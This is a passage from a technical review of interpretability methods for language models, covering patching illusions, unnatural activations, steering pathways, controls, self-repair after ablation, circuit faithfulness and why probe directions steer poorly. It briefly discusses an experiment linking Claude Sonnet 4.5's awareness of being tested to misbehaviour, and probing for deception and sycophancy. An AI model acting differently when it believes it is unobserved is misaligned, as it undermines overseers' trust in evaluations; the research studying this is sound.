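The hardest part of the dispute is what counts as the true explanation. Someone could describe the three-unit network as containing two extra channels for $x$, along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), whose effects on the output always cancel. On that description, patching one of them would reveal a real channel. Makelov and colleagues accept that no experiment on this network can refute the description, because rotating the axes turns the "illusory" direction into the "real" one. But they find it implausible for language models, because the argument for illusory directions applies to nearly every MLP layer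 between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those layers contained strong channels that happened to cancel.

### Activations the model never produces

The illusion is an example of a more general problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that three common interventions (adding an average difference, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS) all move activations away from the values the model normally produces.

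Copying individual neurons' values between real runs can also produce activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, and two runs give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that such copying eventually leads outside any set of natural activations, unless the set is a box aligned with the neurons.

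Unnatural activations don't always matter. In the four-unit network, setting C to 5 has no effect on the output, while setting D to 1 opens a pathway that the network doesn't use. Grant and colleagues call the first kind of case harmless and the second pernicious, and stress that the classification depends on the claim being made. Setting D to 1 is fine as evidence that D can cause refusals, but misleading as evidence that D causes them when the network runs normally. They also trained DAS with an extra penalty that kept its interventions closer to natural activations, without reducing its accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model. But they had no general way to tell which unnatural activations were pernicious.

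Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Like D, each pathway is inactive on every test prompt but can change the answer if an intervention activates it. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and see which successful interventions stopped working. One task was choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was choosing a singular or plural verb.

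The models had their own mechanism for the pronoun task, but DAS often used the planted pathways instead. When a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on it. For verbs, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in the largest Qwen model. Even when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that carried most of the real signal, it succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases on the pronoun task, mostly through planted pathways.

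Rejecting interventions that produce unusual activations doesn't screen out misleading successes. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than genuine successes, at least when measured by distance to the nearest natural example. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough to trigger a helpful hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

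A better test is to hold each later neuron in the network within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the intervention's effect disappears. Liu and Chen found that this identified the wrong-mechanism successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When every neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unnatural, the scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A more elaborate version helped in only some of those cases.

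Only the models without planted pathways bear on the dispute between Makelov and Wu. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in these models relied on neurons outside their normal range. Even when DAS couldn't use the strongest directions in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, none of its 2,232 successes relied on such neurons. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that real signals spread over many directions. The exception was the Qwen model, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task looked suspicious under the same restriction.

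So researchers have good reason to distrust a direction that an optimizer found, especially if the optimizer had to avoid the obvious ones, but little evidence that standard patching often misleads them in this way. The test behind this conclusion covered only simple grammatical tasks in fairly small models. It also covered only one kind of hidden pathway, since it missed at least 97% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron in range.

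### How steering reaches the output

Steering usually takes a model further from its natural activations than patching does. The added vector might change the output by changing a variable that the model goes on to compute with, or by making certain words more likely regardless of that variable's value. Joshi and colleagues accept that successful steering identifies a "control handle", but they require further evidence, such as transfer to new data, before anyone concludes that the vector represents a concept the model uses.

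In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task that separates the two possibilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the text it had written. If the model computes from the representation, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

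It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed to match. They also copied in the representation from a run that had continued differently. In the first version, the model then followed the current move 80% of the time and the other run's continuation 20%. An edit that just pushed the model towards one answer would have failed these tests.

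The researchers then tried a standard kind of steering on the same task. They made a "function vector" by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrated the task correctly. This vector produced the target state on 64% of new examples, not far below the rate for the direct edit. But at most 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation space that held the state. The two interventions would have looked much the same from their outputs alone.

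They also tested function vectors on two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen and translating English into Spanish with Llama. Each prompt contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. For comparison, the researchers copied in activations from the matching prompt with unshuffled answers, at the chosen layer and every later one, which restored the right answer on every prompt. The table shows each intervention's effect as a share of the effect of this copying.

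| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts, and copying in the activation that the model has when it does the task normally has almost no effect at this layer. Steering therefore didn't work by recreating that activation. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did little or made things worse, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, three other vectors built from related activations worked slightly better than the function vector, and a random vector reached 17.5%.

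These results don't show that steering never changes a natural variable. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and edited only the last token of the prompt. At that layer, information about the task may still be in earlier tokens, in which case copying the last token's activation would fail regardless of what steering does.

Research on the pathways suggests that the answer varies. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that a vector's effect depends largely on which words the model's final matrix maps it to, and that steering fails at layers where a concept is present but not aligned with the output. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that a vector added near the last layer of a mathematics model acts directly on the output and through one MLP, largely bypassing attention. Steering for refusal involves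 more of the network. According to *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), it acts through MLPs and the information that attention heads copy, and preventing it from changing which tokens the heads attend to makes little difference. A vector that acts through many components could still be changing a variable the model uses, but if a vector goes almost straight to the output, its success is little evidence of how the model normally decides.

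### Controls that make success informative

A working intervention supports an explanation to the extent that it would have failed if the explanation were wrong. Random locations are a useful control, but Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that the edits tested there must be as good as the edit at the favoured location. To support a claim about the model's normal mechanism, the intervention should also work with natural values and at natural strength. An intervention that works only at 77 times the natural strength may still be useful for control. When a patch along one direction succeeds, copying the whole activation is an easy further check. Makelov and colleagues also recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where no information can bypass the patch at that token.

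None of this shows that the intervention worked because of the variable named in the explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for that. The researcher compares each intervention with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable, and counts only the excess:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{intervention}) - \Delta(\text{control}).$$

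The test case was whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. The multiple-choice prompts included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. When asked to explain their choice, the models seldom mentioned the expert, but they might still have been using the expert's opinion internally as they wrote the explanation.

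In a patching experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, copying activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained the answer shifted its next-word predictions by 0.194. This seemed to support the proposed explanation, but activations from a run where the expert had named a different option shifted the predictions by 0.189. Almost all of the effect came from copying in activations from another run, regardless of which option the expert had named.

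In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found directions that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Erasing them changed the start of the explanation more than erasing random directions with a similar statistical profile. Many studies would have stopped there. For a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions the same way but with scrambled labels, so they carried no information about the expert's choice. Erasing these directions produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. The standard requires this share to be clearly below 50%, so the claim failed.

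A control can also be unfair if it changes the activations by a different amount than the intervention does. Giving the two vectors the same length doesn't prevent this, because erasing a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one test, but in that test the intervention changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass with an obvious alternative explanation.

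The Llama-3.2-1B results also show why researchers should fix their predictions beforehand. On the data used to settle the design, erasing the direction had a small effect of the expected sign, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On new data, the estimate had the opposite sign and the interval included zero. Eftekharizadeh had fixed the layer, the controls and the pass mark before looking at the new data, which ruled out switching to another layer to get a better result.

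The standard has weaknesses. The 50% limit is a judgement, and scrambling the labels also changes some other features of the data. The largest effect was only 0.28% of what actually changing the expert's choice would have done, and a control that explains most of such a small effect might explain little of a large one. Failing the standard means only that this intervention didn't establish the claim, since the model could be using the expert's opinion through components that nobody tested.

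The same approach would strengthen Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The control with random SAE features showed that disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause misbehaviour. A stricter control would build vectors from the same pairs of prompts with the labels "real" and "fictional" shuffled, and check that they changed the activations by as much as the originals. If those vectors also produced misbehaviour, the model's awareness of being tested would be a poor explanation of it.

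## Does a failed ablation show that the explanation is wrong?

Interventions can also lead researchers to reject a correct explanation. A component may produce a behaviour in every ordinary run, yet removing it may barely change that behaviour because other components compensate.

### How much of the lost effect comes back

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model chooses "Mary" to complete sentences about Mary and John, the task that Makelov and colleagues later used. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's.

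When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, this lead fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that directly affected the damaged model's output, and selected eight "backup name movers". They suspected that these backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could make the network more robust to damage.

That can't be the general cause, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. (The Hydra of Greek myth grew new heads when someone cut one off.) They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one attention layer at a time. For each layer they compared two quantities:

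- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with all other layers held fixed.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

To measure the compensation, they added up the changes in later layers' direct effects. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logits. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit and now lowered it less.

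In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the lost direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the researchers declined to give a typical percentage. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the lost direct effect.

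Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from another head or MLP. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rest grows by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so more than a third of the loss is recovered. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

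### Backups or brakes

Researchers writing in 2026 disagree about whether the compensating parts are really backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that they are. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers raised the backup heads' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the correct name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they repeated the ablation with the backup heads frozen at their outputs from the undamaged run, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response does keep the behaviour going.

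Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair happens because parts of the model always push against the main signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the push against it. Self-repair would then need no component that switches on only after damage. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect. They weakened and then reversed these neurons' signal in steps, and measured the contributions of 81 later parts. Of these, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of the 68 moved against the signal. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then jumped.

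In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads the researchers could test also followed a line. But the evidence for the exact shape is limited, because they checked the lines only at points between those used to fit them. They also studied mainly one task, which had a one-word answer.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since Gong and colleagues also found that removing more name movers gradually increases the backup heads' response. The remaining disagreement affects what an explanation should include. An account of how the undamaged model works should include a part that always opposes the signal, but a truly dormant backup belongs only in an account of what the model does after damage.

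Undamaged models show other evidence of opposition. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. The strength of this correction depends on the previous layer's output, so weakening one layer also weakens the correction. But this pattern can't explain the backup name movers, because GPT-2 doesn't show it.

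Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured both kinds of compensation on the same name-choosing task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from other components contributing more, 0.32 from suppressing heads having less effect, and the remainder from normalisation.

They also removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from Pythia models of different sizes. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it, while the largest, with 12 billion, recovered about 0.12 logits. One reason is that the largest model has less suppression to release (0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smallest). Ablation may therefore be more reliable in large models for this task, but the 70% recovery in Chinchilla shows that a model with billions of parameters can still compensate strongly.

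### Telling the causes of a null result apart

Suppose ablating component A barely changes a behaviour, although other evidence suggests that A produces it. Component B may be enough to produce the behaviour on its own, as in the four-unit network, where A and B are both always active. B may instead be a backup that acts only once A is damaged. Or the ablation may have had an effect that the researcher's measure was too coarse to detect.

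The last possibility is the easiest to check. If an ablation cut the lead of "Mary" in GPT-2 small from 3.56 logits to 1, the odds in its favour would fall to less than 3 to 1, but "Mary" would still be ahead. A researcher who only counted correct answers would miss this large change in the logits.

The table shows how other tests separate the three cases. In the last column, B has nothing to do with the behaviour.

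| Test | A and B are each sufficient | B acts only after A is damaged | The measure is too coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A and B together | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears | Same result as ablating A alone |
| Restore only B's clean activation in a corrupted run | Behaviour returns | Little returns | Nothing returns |
| Measure B's direct effect before and after ablating A | No change | It rises | No change |

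Joint ablation can reveal redundancy, but it doesn't show whether both components were already doing the job or one was a dormant backup. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Restoring a component's clean activation works if the component was already doing the job in the clean run, but a dormant backup's clean activation contains little to restore. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of its activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the undamaged model, so finding it requires damaging the model first.

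An ablation can show an effect on one measure and almost none on another. In the toy transformer that learned to copy in both attention blocks, removing one block should lower the logits even if the probability of the right answer stays close to 1.

### What to put in the ablated component's place

A null result can also depend on what value replaces a component's output. Wang and colleagues avoided replacing a head's output with zero because later components may rely on its average output as a constant, and because zeros gave noisy results. They used the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information about who gave what to whom but kept the grammar.

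Ahmad and colleagues show that the usual replacements for a neuron's activation can have very different effects, even though an experimenter might describe them all as "removing the neuron". Suppose the activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. Replacing 6 with the midpoint, 4, removes the signal. Replacing it with 0 pushes the activation past the value for a false statement, to twice as far below the midpoint. Replacing it with a value resampled from a balanced set of statements changes little if that value comes from a true statement, but reverses the signal if it comes from a false one.

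The choice also affects faithfulness, the usual score for a circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%.$$

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong name. Three choices made a consistent difference:

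- Ablating the connections between components, rather than whole components, raised the score. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well above 100%.
- Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every token, rather than keeping each head intact at the tokens where the circuit uses it, lowered the score.

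Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few above 10,000%. Other circuits have similar problems. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores as far apart as 7% and 348% for circuits that process ambiguous sentences.

In another of Miller and colleagues' tests, a model had to name an athlete's sport from three options. Ablating the whole model with average activations gave about 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Ablating it with activations from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport gave 0%, because these activations supplied a wrong answer. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers say what they ablated and what they put in its place.

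Even a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit without the backup heads scored about as well as theirs, so they also required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same heads were removed from both. Their circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes such as the name movers. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead.

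### Ablations that remove a precondition

An ablation that destroys a behaviour can mislead too, because the component may only have supplied something the behaviour needs in general. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because researchers compiled it from a written program. After each character, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head the characters' positions, and the head uses nothing else from that connection.

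Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, because the head needs position information. Replacing it with values from another input has no effect, because the positions are the same in every input. The connection is necessary, but it carries no information about which characters are "x". Whether it belongs in the explanation depends on whether the researcher also wants to explain how the model works out positions. Similarly, zero ablation in GPT-2 small can remove whatever information indicates that a name should come next, while replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves it.

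Measuring an ablation's effect on unrelated text can reveal broader damage. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more they mattered once the name movers were removed. Removing the top eight along with the name movers changed predictions on unrelated text only slightly. Removing the next eight instead changed them about six times as much, so any loss this caused on the naming task could partly reflect general disruption.

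### What the recipe standard should accept

Ablating the three name mover heads is an obvious intervention recipe for making the model stop preferring the correct name. It fails, even though these heads do copy the name in the undamaged model. Requiring a recipe that ablates a single component would be even worse, because it would reject every correct explanation of a mechanism with an effective backup.

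The recipe standard doesn't have to be this narrow. Wang and colleagues argue that the model finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, so repeating both names should confuse it. To test this, they added a sentence saying that Mary, the correct answer, had a good day, just before the sentence the model had to complete. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have found this trick without the circuit, but they still predicted it correctly from an explanation that a simple ablation seemed to refute.

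If defenders of an explanation could blame every failed ablation on self-repair, the explanation would be impossible to refute. They should have to identify the compensating components and show that freezing or ablating them exposes the original loss. They also need to check whether any similar damage would trigger the same compensation. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage to removing the name movers, and this didn't reveal the backup heads.

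Where nobody has done this, as with the fifteen layers of Phi-4 that seemed to write the wrong sign, self-repair is only one possible explanation. Finding the compensating components may also be difficult. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, Gong and colleagues' ranking agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation of about 0.12). A developer who wants to remove a behaviour still has to find these components, even if the explanation of the undamaged model is correct.

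## Is the best predictor of a behaviour also the best means of changing it?

An intervention can also fail because it pushes the activations in the wrong direction. Researchers often train a probe to detect a concept and then steer with the probe's direction, assuming that the direction that best detects the concept will also best control it. In *AxBench*, linear probes were among the best detectors and nearly the worst at steering. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) calls this a predict/control discrepancy and cites four earlier papers that reported one. If a single direction were best for both detecting and steering, the explanation that did best by the correlate standard would usually also do best by the recipe standard.

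### Why the two directions differ

A probe has to separate inputs that have a concept from inputs that don't. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, which describes how much activations vary among inputs of the same kind. A probe with direction $w$ gives an activation $h$ the score $w^{\top}h$. It works well if the two average scores are far apart compared with the variation within each kind, so a good $w$ makes

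$$\frac{(w^{\top}\Delta\mu)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$$

large. The maximum is at $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. In effect, the best probe divides the mean difference by the covariance, so it relies heavily on whatever varies little within each class. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other classifier ranks inputs more accurately.

Suppose activations have two coordinates that vary independently within each class, with a mean difference between the classes of (2, 1) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The best probe is (2/4, 1/0.25), or (0.5, 4), which is about 56 degrees away from the mean difference. The probe gives the second coordinate eight times as much weight as the first because it is much less noisy, even though it differs less between the classes.

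Now suppose the model's output depends only on the first coordinate. The table compares the two directions and a compromise between them, calculated by adding the average variance (2.125) to each variance before dividing. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random input with the concept higher than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Direction | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC | Change in the first coordinate after a push of length 1 |
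|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (0.5, 4) | 56° | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Compromise, (0.33, 0.42) | 26° | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 0° | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A push along the mean difference moves the output about seven times as far as an equally long push along the best probe, even though the mean difference detects the concept less well. Like unit C in the four-unit network, the second coordinate tracks the concept closely but has no effect on the output.

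If the output depended on the second coordinate instead, the probe's direction would move it more than twice as far as the mean difference would. The covariance only shows what is easy to read, not what the model uses. When nobody knows what the model uses, the mean difference is the safer choice, because adding all of it changes every coordinate by the average difference between activations with the concept and those without it. A push of only (0.15, 1.23) along the probe's direction raises the probe's score just as much, but barely changes the first coordinate.

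A rise in a probe's score is therefore poor evidence of successful steering. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steer with a carefully regularised probe and set the steering strength so that the probe's estimated probability of the concept reaches an extreme target, such as 0.9999. They report success in 100% of cases, but setting the strength this way guarantees that result whatever the model then writes. They acknowledge this problem and also had a language model judge the generated text. By that measure, their directions changed the sentiment more than those of one rival method.

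The example also depends on the probe predicting whether the concept is present in the input, not what the model does. If a researcher labelled each input by the model's output instead, the first coordinate would predict the labels perfectly, so it would be both the best predictor and the best direction to push.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest another source of the discrepancy, which they call echo features, though they describe the idea as speculative. Attention copies information between tokens, so a model might store "this word is toxic" and "the previous word was toxic" along different directions. A probe trained on the last token of a prompt, perhaps a harmless function word, might learn only the second direction. But the toxicity of the next word might depend more on the first, so the best intervention would combine the two directions in proportions that the probe doesn't show.

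### From the best probe to the mean difference

Most earlier work compared one probe with one mean difference, which leaves open where between them each task works best. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions,

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

each rescaled to length 1. A small $\lambda$ gives a strong covariance adjustment, as in the best probe, and a large $\lambda$ gives almost the mean difference. The compromise in the table sets $\lambda$ to the average variance per dimension, which they call $\tau$.

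Sadeghi and Becker tested two concepts in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the probe had to distinguish true from false answers, and steering had to make the true answer more likely relative to the likeliest false one. For sentiment, the probe had to distinguish positive from negative reviews, and steering had to make positive words more likely relative to negative ones. Because a direction can seem to steer better if it disrupts the model more, they compared all directions at the same level of disruption, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

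In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best at or near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was an early layer of Llama where steering with the mean difference didn't make the model more truthful.

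The size of the gap depended on the texts. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". In a second version, the probe and the steering used the same texts. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, which is close to the best probe, as a share of the mean difference's effect.

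| Concept | Model | Different texts | Same texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

Gemma's 130% reflects a weak mean difference, whose effect on truthfulness fell by two thirds when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Even in Gemma, the strongest steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

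The best steering direction's exact position in the series was less stable. In the main experiment, a direction partway along the series steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference did. With matching texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. It also varied with the layer, and with whether the researchers added the direction or rotated the activation towards it. The results are a good reason to steer with a direction closer to the mean difference than to the best probe, but they don't show that the mean difference itself is best.

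Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the behaviour. At $\lambda = \tau$, the directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so they should steer weakly. The effects predicted this way had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones along the series, though they were consistently too low for Gemma.

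The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model could answer a trivia question. The labels came from the model's own answers, and it had declined to answer most of the questions labelled "unknown". On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the probe's direction was 73% to 100% as effective as the mean difference at making it say "I don't know". Based on the two-coordinate example, we would expect a smaller gap when labels record behaviour, though this concept differs from the others in more than its labels.

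The two directions can also be combined, using the probe to select which questions to steer and the mean difference to steer them. For the same loss of correct answers, steering only the questions the probe flagged turned more of these inconsistent errors into "I don't know" than steering every question. The gain in Qwen was 25 percentage points instead of 12, but the difference was small in the other two models.

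Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps between the models' activations fitted on neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, and this share was lower than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. Models may therefore be more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. The evidence for this is weak, because nine of the cases were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set beforehand, and all 12 come from the same three models. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering.

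### Exceptions and simpler causes

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the usual pattern for two of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression was best for detecting deception and the recognition of high-stakes situations, while the mean difference was best for steering them. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim, and they attribute this partly to the data. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection, so choosing a layer by probe accuracy may mean steering at the wrong layer.

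Probes can steer well in other cases too. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave the same Llama model a system prompt from the developer that conflicted with the user's instructions. For example, one asked for an answer in JSON and the other for plain text. Across four such conflicts, the model followed the system prompt 13.2% of the time. Steering with the covariance-adjusted direction, which separated the outcomes best, raised this only to 15.6%. Steering with the average direction of four ordinary probes, one trained for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. None of the four probes came close to that figure on its own. Averaging may have cancelled cues specific to one conflict and kept what all four shared.

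The labels in this experiment recorded which instruction the model followed, but the best detector still steered badly. Labelling by behaviour doesn't guarantee a good steering direction, because real activations contain many other signals that accompany the outcome. The steering comparison didn't include the plain mean difference, so it doesn't show whether the averaged probe was the best choice.

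Some failures may come from weak probes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablating directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Ablating a direction with a validation score of 0.632 had no effect, although it predicted the change better than chance. Ablating one that scored 0.710 also had no effect, but ablating a third, which scored 0.778, reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to establish a threshold, and weak probes can't explain Sadeghi and Becker's results, in which nearly perfect probes steered truthfulness poorly.

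For some properties, there may be no good steering direction. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted from the activations whether an answer would be correct. The paper also tests seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the mean difference and a method trained by reinforcement learning. None consistently increased the number of correct answers, although the tests were small. A signal of correctness may only reflect that the earlier steps went well, in which case strengthening it wouldn't repair a bad step.

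### Readable features and useful features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies thousands of ready-made directions, and people often choose among them by their labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs with more readable features are also better for steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's score.

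They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. The correlation was 0.298, so the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs (0.54), but there was no clear relationship among those with more than 500 active features per token.

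The researchers then chose features by their effect on the model's output. They amplified one feature at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and favoured the features that changed it most in either direction. The steering score at least roughly doubled in all three models, rising from 0.133 to 0.328 in the smallest.

They report that the link between readability and usefulness disappears after this selection, with a correlation of −0.069. But that correlation is between readability and each SAE's percentage improvement, not its steering score after selection. The more readable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, so they could improve by the same percentage as the others and still steer better. The experiment supports choosing features by their effects, but it doesn't show that readability is irrelevant among the features that steer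 best.

A feature's label can mislead because it usually describes the text that activates the feature, which may have little to do with the feature's effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on its output. Few features score highly on both measures. When they discarded features with low output scores, SAE steering became two to three times as effective, making it competitive with methods that use labelled data. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that the features most correlated with a behaviour aren't the best ones for steering it.

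Choosing features by their effects makes sense under the recipe standard, but it can favour wrong explanations. For example, it would give unit D in the four-unit network a high score.

### Using a predictor to choose sentences

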